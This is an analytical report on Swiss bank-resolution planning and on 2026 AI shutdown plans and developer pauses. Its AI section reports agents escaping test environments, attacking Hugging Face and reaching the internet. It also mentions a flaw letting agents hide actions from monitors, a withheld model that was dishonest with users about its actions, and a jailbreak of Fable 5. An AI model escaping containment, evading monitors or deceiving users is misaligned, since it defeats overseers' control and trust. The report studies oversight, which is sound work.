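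| First Republic (US, May 2023) | Yes: closure and immediate sale to JPMorgan Chase | Shareholders, bondholders and the deposit insurance fund | No special protection of deposits, but the fund shared losses with the buyer |

The Single Resolution Board, the euro area's resolution authority, came closest to the intended procedure with Banco Popular, which had run out of cash. Overnight, the Board wrote off the shares and AT1 bonds, converted the tier 2 bonds into new shares and sold those to Santander. The branches opened the next morning under a stronger owner, and taxpayers covered none of the losses. But even here the Board departed from its plan, which had named a bail-in as the preferred strategy. It sold the bank instead because a bail-in would not have relieved the cash shortage quickly enough.

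About two weeks later, the Board declined to resolve the two Veneto banks because it did not expect their failure to seriously harm financial stability. That left them to Italian insolvency law. But Italy argued to the European Commission that liquidating them without state aid would badly damage the regional economy, and the Commission allowed Italy to subsidise the sale to Intesa.

The American authorities used their standard tools but changed who was protected. On Friday, 10 March 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) prepared to pay Silicon Valley Bank's depositors up to the insured limit of $250,000 and told them to wait for a share of the proceeds for anything above it. About nine-tenths of the bank's deposits were above the limit. By Sunday evening the government had invoked a systemic risk exception, which had been in American law since 1991, and promised to protect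 all deposits there and at Signature Bank. The law already specified who had to agree to the exception and made other banks cover its cost through a levy, whereas the Swiss ministers had to write their exception during the crisis.

These six failures involved only about four separate decisions, because the Veneto banks were one case and the US government protected the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in the same announcement. Shareholders lost money in all of the cases and bondholders in most, so governments do sometimes impose losses on investors in a sizeable bank. The cases also show that authorities may use their resolution powers without following the strategy they had planned.

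The six cases offer no direct evidence about a bail-in of the kind FINMA had prepared, because no authority recapitalised a bank and reopened it with its former bondholders as owners. In every case another bank took over all or much of the business, as UBS did with Credit Suisse. This may mean that authorities prefer buyers to bail-ins, or only that buyers are easy to find for banks of this size. First Republic, the largest of the six, had assets of about $230 billion. The cases cannot show what a government would do about a much larger bank that nobody can buy over a weekend.

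### UBS without a Swiss buyer

At the end of 2023 UBS had assets of about $1.7 trillion, nearly twice Swiss annual output. The next-largest Swiss bank, Raiffeisen, had about CHF 300 billion, so no domestic bank could take over UBS as UBS took over Credit Suisse.

A foreign buyer is conceivable, but the methods of March 2023 would not work as well. The Federal Council could not suspend the votes of an American or French bank's shareholders by decree. The buyer's own supervisors and competition authorities would have to approve the purchase within days and accept responsibility for a much larger bank while it was failing. If the Swiss state again had to guarantee losses, it would use taxpayers' money to help a foreign company buy the country's largest bank.

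So the authorities would probably have to choose between resolution and nationalisation. Their account of 2023 implies that they would now be more willing to use resolution if there were no buyer. But if, as some argue, no government will bail in a global bank, nationalisation is more likely.

A rough calculation suggests that a government would accept a riskier bail-in if the alternative were nationalisation rather than the loss guarantee of 2023. That guarantee was for CHF 9 billion, while a disorderly bankruptcy might have cost CHF 1,600 billion. A government that compared only these two figures would have chosen a bail-in only if it put the chance of the bail-in leading to such a bankruptcy below about 0.6%. If the alternative were nationalisation with an expected loss to the state of CHF 32 billion, close to the gap between Credit Suisse's book value and its market value at the end of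 2022, the government would accept a risk of up to 2%.

That is more than three times the earlier limit, but still low for a procedure nobody has tried on a global bank. Both sums would be larger for UBS, so the limit could rise or fall. The calculation also assumes that nationalisation is safe, but it would not be for Switzerland, whose annual output is smaller than UBS's balance sheet.

Like the merger, nationalisation would let clients learn on Monday morning that their bank had a strong owner. The state could also act without a buyer's consent. But it would take on the bank's future losses, and it might spare the holders of the bail-in bonds. To avoid sparing them, a government could convert the bonds first and then give the recapitalised bank a temporary public guarantee. Cautious ministers might find this combination the least frightening choice, and it would use most of FINMA's plan.

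### The public liquidity backstop

UBS would need public loans under either option. The bank argues that its own liquidity gives substantial protection. Observer's *UBS CEO Sergio Ermotti Wants Limits on Swiss Regulators’ Power to Intervene* (2026) reports an average liquidity coverage ratio of 178.7% for the third quarter of 2026, with $324.3 billion in liquid assets. UBS is a healthier bank than Credit Suisse was, but Credit Suisse had a similar ratio, 180%, in September 2022, just before the first run.

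The loans could be very large. Credit Suisse borrowed CHF 168 billion, or 45% of the deposits it had held before the first run. UBS had just under $800 billion in customer deposits at the end of 2023, so loans in the same proportion would be about $360 billion.

Switzerland still has not put its public liquidity backstop into ordinary law. Both chambers of parliament suspended the bill to consider it together with the other rules for large banks. On 13 October 2026 the economic committee of the Council of States, the upper house, approved it by 9 votes to 0 with 3 abstentions, according to AWP's *WAK-Ständerat für Public Liquidity Backstop* (2026). The full chamber was expected to take up the bill in its winter session, but no vote had been reported by 3 December.

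The dispute is over whether banks should pay for the backstop in advance, since hardly anyone opposes the backstop itself. The committee wants a fee only from systemically important banks with substantial foreign business, currently only UBS. It also wants the fee to take into account a bank's bail-in debt, its long-term funding and the collateral it has prepared at foreign central banks. The Swiss Bankers Association calls the fee a special tax on UBS and points out that a bank using the backstop would already pay premiums and interest.

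A minority of the committee opposed any fee because banks would have no legal right to the loans. Without that right, the authorities could still refuse to lend when a bank needed the money. A law creating the backstop would still make a resolution easier to fund, and it would let FINMA plan around an instrument that parliament had approved in calm conditions.

Separate proposals would help banks borrow against collateral before they need the backstop. The Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) describes minimum amounts of collateral that systemically important banks would have to prepare for loans from the SNB or foreign central banks, and a simpler way to transfer collateral to the SNB. The proposals address a failure at Credit Suisse, which had too little collateral ready. UBS supports preparing collateral but opposes having to hold more liquid assets as its first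 line of defence.

### Capital behind the foreign subsidiaries

The most contested reform concerns how UBS's Swiss parent bank finances its stakes in foreign subsidiaries. Current rules require the parent to back 60% of the stakes' value with capital, and AT1 bonds can cover a quarter of that. CET1 therefore has to cover only 45% of the value, and debt can finance much of the rest.

When a subsidiary loses value or the parent has to sell it cheaply, the whole loss reduces the parent's CET1, including capital meant to support the parent's other business. FX News Group's *Swiss Federal Council draws lessons from Credit Suisse crisis* reports the government's view that this kept Credit Suisse from consistently selling parts of its business when it needed to.

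For a subsidiary with a book value of CHF 10 billion, the table shows how much of the loss from a forced sale the parent would have to cover with CET1 capital meant for its other business.

| Sale price, CHF billion | Loss | Uncovered with 45% CET1 | Uncovered with 90% | Uncovered with 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 | 0 |

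The choice between 90% and 100% matters only if the subsidiary is almost worthless, but the move from 45% to 90% matters in any sale below about half of book value, which a bank in a crisis may well have to accept.

The Federal Council proposed 100% in its bill of 22 April 2026. The bill's stated aims, according to Bahar's *Too big to fail reforms*, are to strengthen financial stability and make both resolution and state intervention less likely. In September the Council of States voted 29 to 16 for 90%, as Bloomberg's *UBS Vows to Keep Fighting Swiss Capital Push After Vote Defeat* reports. Keller-Sutter accepted the change. The SNB's vice president, Antoine Martin, called 90% a good amount but said 100% would have been better for financial stability, according to Bloomberg's *SNB Welcomes 90% UBS Capital Plan Adopted by Upper House*.

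On 24 November the economic committee of the National Council, the lower house, also chose 90%, by 13 votes to 12 over a rival proposal of 80%, according to UA.News' *Swiss committee backs 90% capital coverage for UBS structures*. The full National Council is due to debate the bill on 16 December 2026, according to UA.News' *Swiss regulator approves UBS crisis plan*. If it adopts the same text as the Council of States, the two chambers will have no differences to reconcile, though there could still be a referendum.

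UBS wants a requirement of no more than 50%. In its reply to the government's original consultation, the bank said that full backing went far beyond what the government had proposed in 2024 and was disproportionate and out of line with international rules (summarised in FX News Group's *UBS responds to Federal Council’s consultation on amendment to the Banking Act*). After the September vote, it said the measure "fails to address the root causes of the Credit Suisse collapse".

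UBS and the government also disagree about the cost. UBS says it would need about $16 billion of additional CET1 at 90%, while the government estimates only about $9 billion even at 100%, with yearly costs of $0.3–0.5 billion, according to finews' *Beschluss*. The government's figure comes from a static calculation, which may explain part of the gap. Even the higher figure looks affordable. Swissinfo's *What the too-big-to-fail Swiss parliament vote means for UBS* puts UBS's profit at $5.8 billion for the first half of 2026. At that rate, the bank could accumulate $16 billion in about a year and a half if it paid nothing to shareholders. UBS's stronger objection is that its foreign competitors would not face the same requirement.

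UBS is right that capital alone would not have stopped the run on Credit Suisse, but the government's case is mainly that capital keeps options open. A parent bank that can sell a foreign subsidiary at a bad price without ending up short of capital has more ways to save itself before a resolution, and FINMA has more ways to break up the group during one.

The alternative UBS supported would have let AT1 bonds cover half of the backing. Unlike CET1, these bonds absorb losses only after someone decides to write them off or convert them, and the last such decision is still before the Swiss courts.

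### More than one way to resolve the bank

In September 2025, FINMA (2025) said that UBS needed options beyond the preferred bail-in and that this would also require changes in the law. According to Hirt (2026), in *Finanzmarktaufsicht*, FINMA particularly wants a firm legal basis for an orderly sale of the whole bank and for an orderly exit from the market through several partial sales. FINMA's stated aim is to avoid both emergency law and state support for a bank's solvency.

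The package that the Federal Council put out for consultation from 12 August to 19 November 2026 includes additional resolution options. The current rules focus on restructuring, and the draft also covers other forms of resolution, according to Mondaq's *Federal Council Launches Consultation On Amendments To Banking Act And Liquidity Ordinance*. FINMA (2026) supports the package.

FINMA could order UBS to be sold, but it would still need a willing buyer. Partial sales look more promising, because foreign banks could bid for the American wealth management business or for asset management without taking on the whole group, and the Swiss business could remain under Swiss ownership. But such sales take months, so FINMA would probably have to begin with a bail-in and public loans to keep the bank open in the meantime.

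After reviewing the bank failures of 2023, the FSB also made cross-border bail-ins and the combined use of several resolution tools part of its continuing work on resolution. The two topics are connected because an authority that converts bonds on a Sunday and sells subsidiaries over the following year needs foreign courts and regulators to recognise each step. The FSB can develop common practice, but it cannot change national securities laws.

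UBS has made some progress on the American part of this problem. On 8 July 2026, a division of the SEC told the bank that it would not recommend enforcement action. PYMNTS's *SEC Clears Path for UBS Crisis Resolution Plans* (2026) describes this as removing a potential legal obstacle to UBS's resolution plans. An assurance from SEC staff is better than the lawyers' opinion Credit Suisse had to rely on, but it does not bind the courts, so investors could still sue.

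The package would also give FINMA more power before a resolution begins. FINMA could intervene when a bank's condition deteriorates significantly, without waiting for a danger of insolvency or a breach of the law. It could impose fines of up to 10% of average annual operating income. UBS has asked for clearer grounds for intervention and a way to challenge FINMA's decisions in court. Clearer grounds might help FINMA too, since the dispute over the AT1 bonds showed how damaging a vague trigger can be. But court challenges that delayed an intervention would defeat its purpose.

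The Federal Council's summary of the package mentions no change in who decides on a resolution. The Federal Council plans to send the bill to parliament in 2027. The changes to the law could take effect no earlier than the beginning of 2029, and the new liquidity requirements only from 2033. If UBS got into trouble before these changes took effect, the authorities would have to work largely with the law they had in 2023.

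### FINMA's assessment of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 FINMA announced that it considered UBS's preferred resolution strategy implementable. The strategy is a single-point-of-entry bail-in, as it was for Credit Suisse. cash.ch's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS* reports that a successful restructuring would also need extensive liquidity support from the public backstop. FINMA's finding therefore depends on an instrument that parliament has not yet put into ordinary law.

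FINMA also approved the recovery plan that UBS had submitted in 2025. UBS had revised the signals that would trigger the plan and made more cautious assumptions about how much it could raise by selling assets. cash.ch adds that the bank had analysed more crisis scenarios, made it easier to separate parts of the business, and become better at producing valuations and liquidity estimates at short notice. UBS says it has spent more than $1.5 billion on changing its legal structure so that the authorities can wind it down more easily.

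FINMA had given similar assurances about Credit Suisse. Before the collapse, Reuters' *UBS and Credit Suisse Make Further Progress in Emergency Plans* quoted FINMA as saying that both banks had "significantly reduced obstacles to the implementation of the resolution strategy".

The assurance about UBS's resolution strategy goes further than those FINMA published about Credit Suisse before the run. It also draws on experience, because FINMA has since taken a real resolution to the point of signature. FINMA has also shown it will publish an unfavourable result. In September 2025 it said that UBS's emergency plan largely met the legal requirements but was not executable, because UBS had to integrate it better into the group-wide plan. FINMA said that UBS had made substantial progress on this by November 2026.

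FINMA and the FSB also considered the plan for Credit Suisse executable, but the authorities still chose something else. The new finding is therefore weak evidence that ministers and the SNB would choose a bail-in.

FINMA could make its finding more convincing by publishing what it tested and what would have counted as a failure. A useful test would assume that half the deposits leave within six months, roughly as happened at Credit Suisse, and that UBS cannot move all its cash to the group companies that need it. FINMA's *Assessment process for UBS's resolvability* says that the FSB also assesses UBS through its own process. Publishing those results, along with the views of the American and British authorities, would provide an outside check on FINMA's judgement of its own plan.

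Including everyone who has to supply the money would make an exercise a better test of whether the plan would be used. The Federal Council, the SNB and parliament's Finance Delegation could rehearse the decision using a written comparison of a bail-in, partial sales and nationalisation. The ministers never received such a comparison in 2023. The exercise should include a case in which markets are already in turmoil.

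The government could also state in advance how much public support it would give a private sale before choosing resolution instead. Ministers could still exceed the limit in a crisis, but they would have to explain why, and investors in UBS's bail-in bonds would have more reason to believe that their bonds might be converted into shares.

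## AI shutdown plans and what developers did in 2026

An AI shutdown plan is a prepared procedure for suspending, restricting or withdrawing an AI system, with a trigger and someone with the authority to act. A public authority checks UBS's resolution plan, whereas AI developers mostly write their own plans and decide when to apply them. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each stopped some of their own work for safety reasons. The US government also forced Anthropic to withdraw a model already in use.

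### Four kinds of shutdown

News reports use words like "pause" and "shutdown" for four acts with very different consequences:

- Stopping a training run delays future models. The developer loses time and computing power, but nobody outside the company loses anything they already use.
- Withholding a release keeps a finished model from customers. The developer gives up revenue, and customers carry on with what they have.
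- Restricting a deployed model blocks some of its functions or some of its users.
- Withdrawing a deployed model takes it away from everyone who works with it. The harm depends on their fallback capacity, the share of the model's work that they can move at once to another system or to people.

A developer can stop a training run with an internal order and bears most of the losses itself. Only withdrawing a model that people already use puts outsiders in a position like that of a failing bank's customers.

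### What the plans and laws require

| Plan or law | Trigger | Who decides | What follows | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model reaches a "Critical" capability level | OpenAI's management | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None in the framework |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since February 2026 | Serious risk while Anthropic has a significant lead | Anthropic's management | Delay | None in the policy |
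| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | A developer breaks its own published framework | State attorney general and courts | A penalty, but no shutdown | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Breach of duties, or serious concern about a systemic risk | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
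| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | A technology provider fails, deteriorates or stops its service | The financial firm that uses it | A move to another provider or in-house | Penalties set by each country |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model could cause severe harm, including cybersecurity. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well as before release. Management makes the decisions, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a board committee. The framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

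In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic had committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its safeguards, as Axios recalled in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It removed this pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

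The change weakens the pause pledge when it would be most useful, because close competition is what makes such a pledge hard to keep. The argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone falls behind without making anyone safer, since less careful competitors continue. The new condition also depends on how far ahead Anthropic believes it is, which outsiders cannot easily check. In mid-August, the company said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

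Californian law makes pause pledges partly enforceable, because large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which also covers the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It applies to released models, and to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. It therefore leaves out much of what happens during training. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so the law penalises breaking a pause pledge but not removing it first.

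The European Commission has the strongest formal power to withdraw a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it from the EU market. It may first hold talks with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. OpenAI's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $12.4 billion. If it earned the same in the second half, a fine of 3% of annual revenue for ignoring such an order would be about $740 million. However, the act does not require the Commission to check how users would manage without the model.

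DORA, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025, requires the users of technology services to plan. A firm that relies on an outside technology service for a critical or important function must have an exit strategy. It must identify alternatives, plan how to transfer its data and work, and test the plan sufficiently. Its contract must also require the provider to keep the service running during a transition period. As a last resort, supervisors can order firms to suspend their use of a provider that the EU has designated as critical.

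If a bank uses an AI model for a critical function, these rules should give it some fallback capacity. But the transition period helps only if the provider is allowed to keep providing the service, and a government order to the provider can take effect the same day.

### The developers' steps in 2026

The table lists the main cases. "Improvised" means that managers chose the step without a published rule that clearly required it.

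| Step | Kind of shutdown | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops research runs that use code or online tools, July | Stopping training and tests | Different for each workload | Improvised |
| OpenAI stops insufficiently secured work on its Astra model, 7 August | Stopping training and tests | Until each workload met the new standard | Written framework |
| OpenAI stops part of the training of models intended for release, summer | Stopping training | Two weeks | Improvised |
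| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run, summer | Stopping training | Until 28 August | Improvised |
| Anthropic stops external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, summer | Stopping training and tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Improvised |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models, September | Stopping training | 11 days | Improvised, beyond a new internal rule |
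| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Withholding a release | Still withheld in mid-November | Managers' judgement after safety tests |
| Anthropic disables Claude Fable 5, 12 June | Withdrawing a deployed model | 19 days | Government order |

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited form of code execution, then checked each workload before letting it resume.

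OpenAI had also paused staff access to another model, which it had trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) attributes the pause to new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI was withdrawing a model already in use, but the only users were its employees.

The written framework mattered most on 7 August. The night before, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next major model. That day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as a 2023 rule in the framework required.

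OpenAI did not stop all development, however, even though the framework requires a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the level and was specifying the safeguards at the same time. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release, making both decisions itself.

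OpenAI announced a broader pause on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The largest planned run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, and OpenAI restarted it ten days later.

OpenAI's explanations for this pause are not quite consistent. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused certain training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. The framework classifies models by capability, and Astra had not taken part in the attack, so the capability thresholds alone do not explain why OpenAI paused training of its latest models generally.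 OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach beyond the current framework. Managers seem to have improvised most of the pause, and the Astra finding seems to have been a further reason for it.

OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but has not quantified the delays. Its only published estimate is that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the pause would affect later releases but not the next model, which he still expected soon, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business site Yicai.

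According to the same article, some commenters suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they were right. The timing counts somewhat against marketing, because investors were already disappointed that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had grown only from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, and a delay to future models was unlikely to please them. Some of the paused runs could still have been going badly.

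### The September pause

The August changes included a new internal rule for when monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI's safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This rule is more specific than any published plan in the table because it sets a deadline and makes stopping the default when people are unsure.

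On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The new rule concerned only the suspicious activity, but OpenAI went well beyond it and stopped training its most capable models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's condition for resuming: "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards."

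OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the meantime, it had assigned teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses. The company said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

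These tests are better evidence than a general assurance, since OpenAI admitted that its defences had failed in several ways. But OpenAI set the tests itself and decided when it had passed. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

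OpenAI has also made it faster to stop a run. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a "control room" can cut off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own off switch. Under the August targets, an alert should arrive within 30 minutes of the system surfacing suspicious activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to assess it. A suspicious run could therefore continue for about an hour before anyone gave the order, so noticing the problem and deciding what to do would account for almost all of the delay.

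OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework for this. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

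OpenAI also wants rules that apply to its competitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws partly on TechCrunch, says that OpenAI had paused, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies be required to show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. They did not say who would enforce this.

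The proposed thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become far more capable without crossing the threshold, much as Credit Suisse ran out of cash without reaching its 7% capital trigger.

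### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, says OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. In tests of how well it did what people wanted, the model scored worse than its predecessor and was more often dishonest with users about its actions.

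No published threshold seems to have required the decision. The Preparedness Framework bases its thresholds on a model's capabilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra fell short because of its behavior. Managers therefore applied an internal standard, and nobody outside the company knows what score would have been good enough.

PYMNTS calls OpenAI's decision to hold back the model a cancellation, while the Associated Press calls it a delay. In mid-November OpenAI still listed the model among those it was holding back until they met its safety standards. The company has published no estimate of the lost revenue. Customers still had the earlier Astra model, so nobody needed a fallback. OpenAI announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies were under pressure to show restraint. OpenAI stood to gain from looking careful, but it also held back a product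 it had been about to sell.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber evaluations, in which outside testers assess a model's hacking abilities, and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links the training pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions.

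Her article describes a pause in training unreleased models, which sounds broader than the halt to particular environments described in Anthropic's post. Report's *OpenAI приостановила обучение наиболее эффективных ИИ-моделей* (2026), an Azerbaijani account of reporting by Axios, also describes a partial pause. It adds that Anthropic had since resumed most of the training with stronger monitoring and isolation.

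Anthropic's revised policy required a delay only under narrow conditions, and the company did not say it paused because those conditions were met. Managers appear to have decided case by case. Anthropic's mid-August statement that no pause was required is compatible with this, because it concerned the company's most capable models as a whole. The statement suggests that Anthropic preferred to stop particular activities without accepting a general duty to stop. The company has not published what the pause cost.

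Later in the year Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. It said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents, according to TechCrunch as relayed by InfoCom. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have made the same choice under the old pledge. Anthropic has still paused since removing the pledge, but the removal has made its pauses harder to predict.

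### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave selected cybersecurity partners access to Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

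The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, the only way it could comply, and announced this the same day. Its other models stayed available.

DeepLearning.AI's article *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the directive to the Department of Commerce. The government had published no statement confirming the order when the consultancy Gartner assessed the order, so much of what is known comes from Anthropic. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The government used a general trade power because it had no dedicated procedure for withdrawing a model.

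Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. With certain prompts, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), a State of AI newsletter that relays the *Wall Street Journal*, attributes the order partly to a chief executive's call to the Treasury secretary.

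Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

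Anthropic's later tests support the objection. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight of the other models the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it had lost its product, but anyone with access to the same models could check it. The government may still have had a reason to act first, since it could not have run such a comparison on a Friday evening and the flaw might have been serious.

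The effect on users is less well documented. According to The State of AI, cloud services and coding tools lost the model at once. Running sessions failed, and new requests went automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. This automatic switch was probably the most useful fallback, because customers did not have to decide anything.

CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complaining that companies had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it. But organisations that are testing or piloting a model do not yet depend on it. Gartner considered the immediate effect on organisations limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. In that time, few users can have stopped maintaining whatever they had used the week before.

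DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* offers a more general reason for optimism, citing a survey by the investment firm a16z in which 81% of large companies used three or more families of AI models. However, the number of suppliers a company has is only loosely related to its ability to replace a model that is shut down, because it may use one model for programming and another for customer service without being able to exchange them.

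The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order. Although Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, it had begun to return earlier, after the government approved access for a group of US organisations on 26 June. Officials probably found it easier to approve a list of known organisations than a product open to the public.

To restore access to the model, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster information about flaws, and staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online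 after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

So for users, the withdrawal had become a restriction. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports complaints about the stricter safeguards and a temporary cap on use. A group called BridgeMind said the model's score on the group's debugging test had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, mainly because so many requests now went to the older model. Nobody has independently verified these results.

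Anthropic drew the lesson that governments and developers need an agreed standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it proposed to rate each method of bypassing safeguards on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can others find it?

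Amazon's method would presumably have scored low on the first question, since weaker models could do the same. Such a rating could make an order like that of 12 June less likely, or at least easier to challenge. But the draft does not define a score at which a developer must withdraw a model. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures immediately, which could be much milder than withdrawing the model.

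### GPT-4o and orders to stop using a model

Users had already reversed a withdrawal. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the models people could choose in ChatGPT, though developers who had built GPT-4o into their own software kept access to it. Many users objected, some because they relied on it for work and others because they had become attached to its manner. Altman promised within a day or so to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within days.

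OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so it had little to lose by giving in, and the episode is weak evidence of what it would do if a model were dangerous. It does show that fallback capacity depends on users as well as technology. OpenAI considered GPT-5 the better model, but many users did not accept it as a substitute.

Governments have also issued orders about particular AI products, and providers have complied quickly when the orders went to them. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT's processing of Italian users' data at the end of March 2023. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy within about a day and restored it four weeks later, after changing its privacy information and controls. Anthropic likewise disabled Fable 5 within hours.

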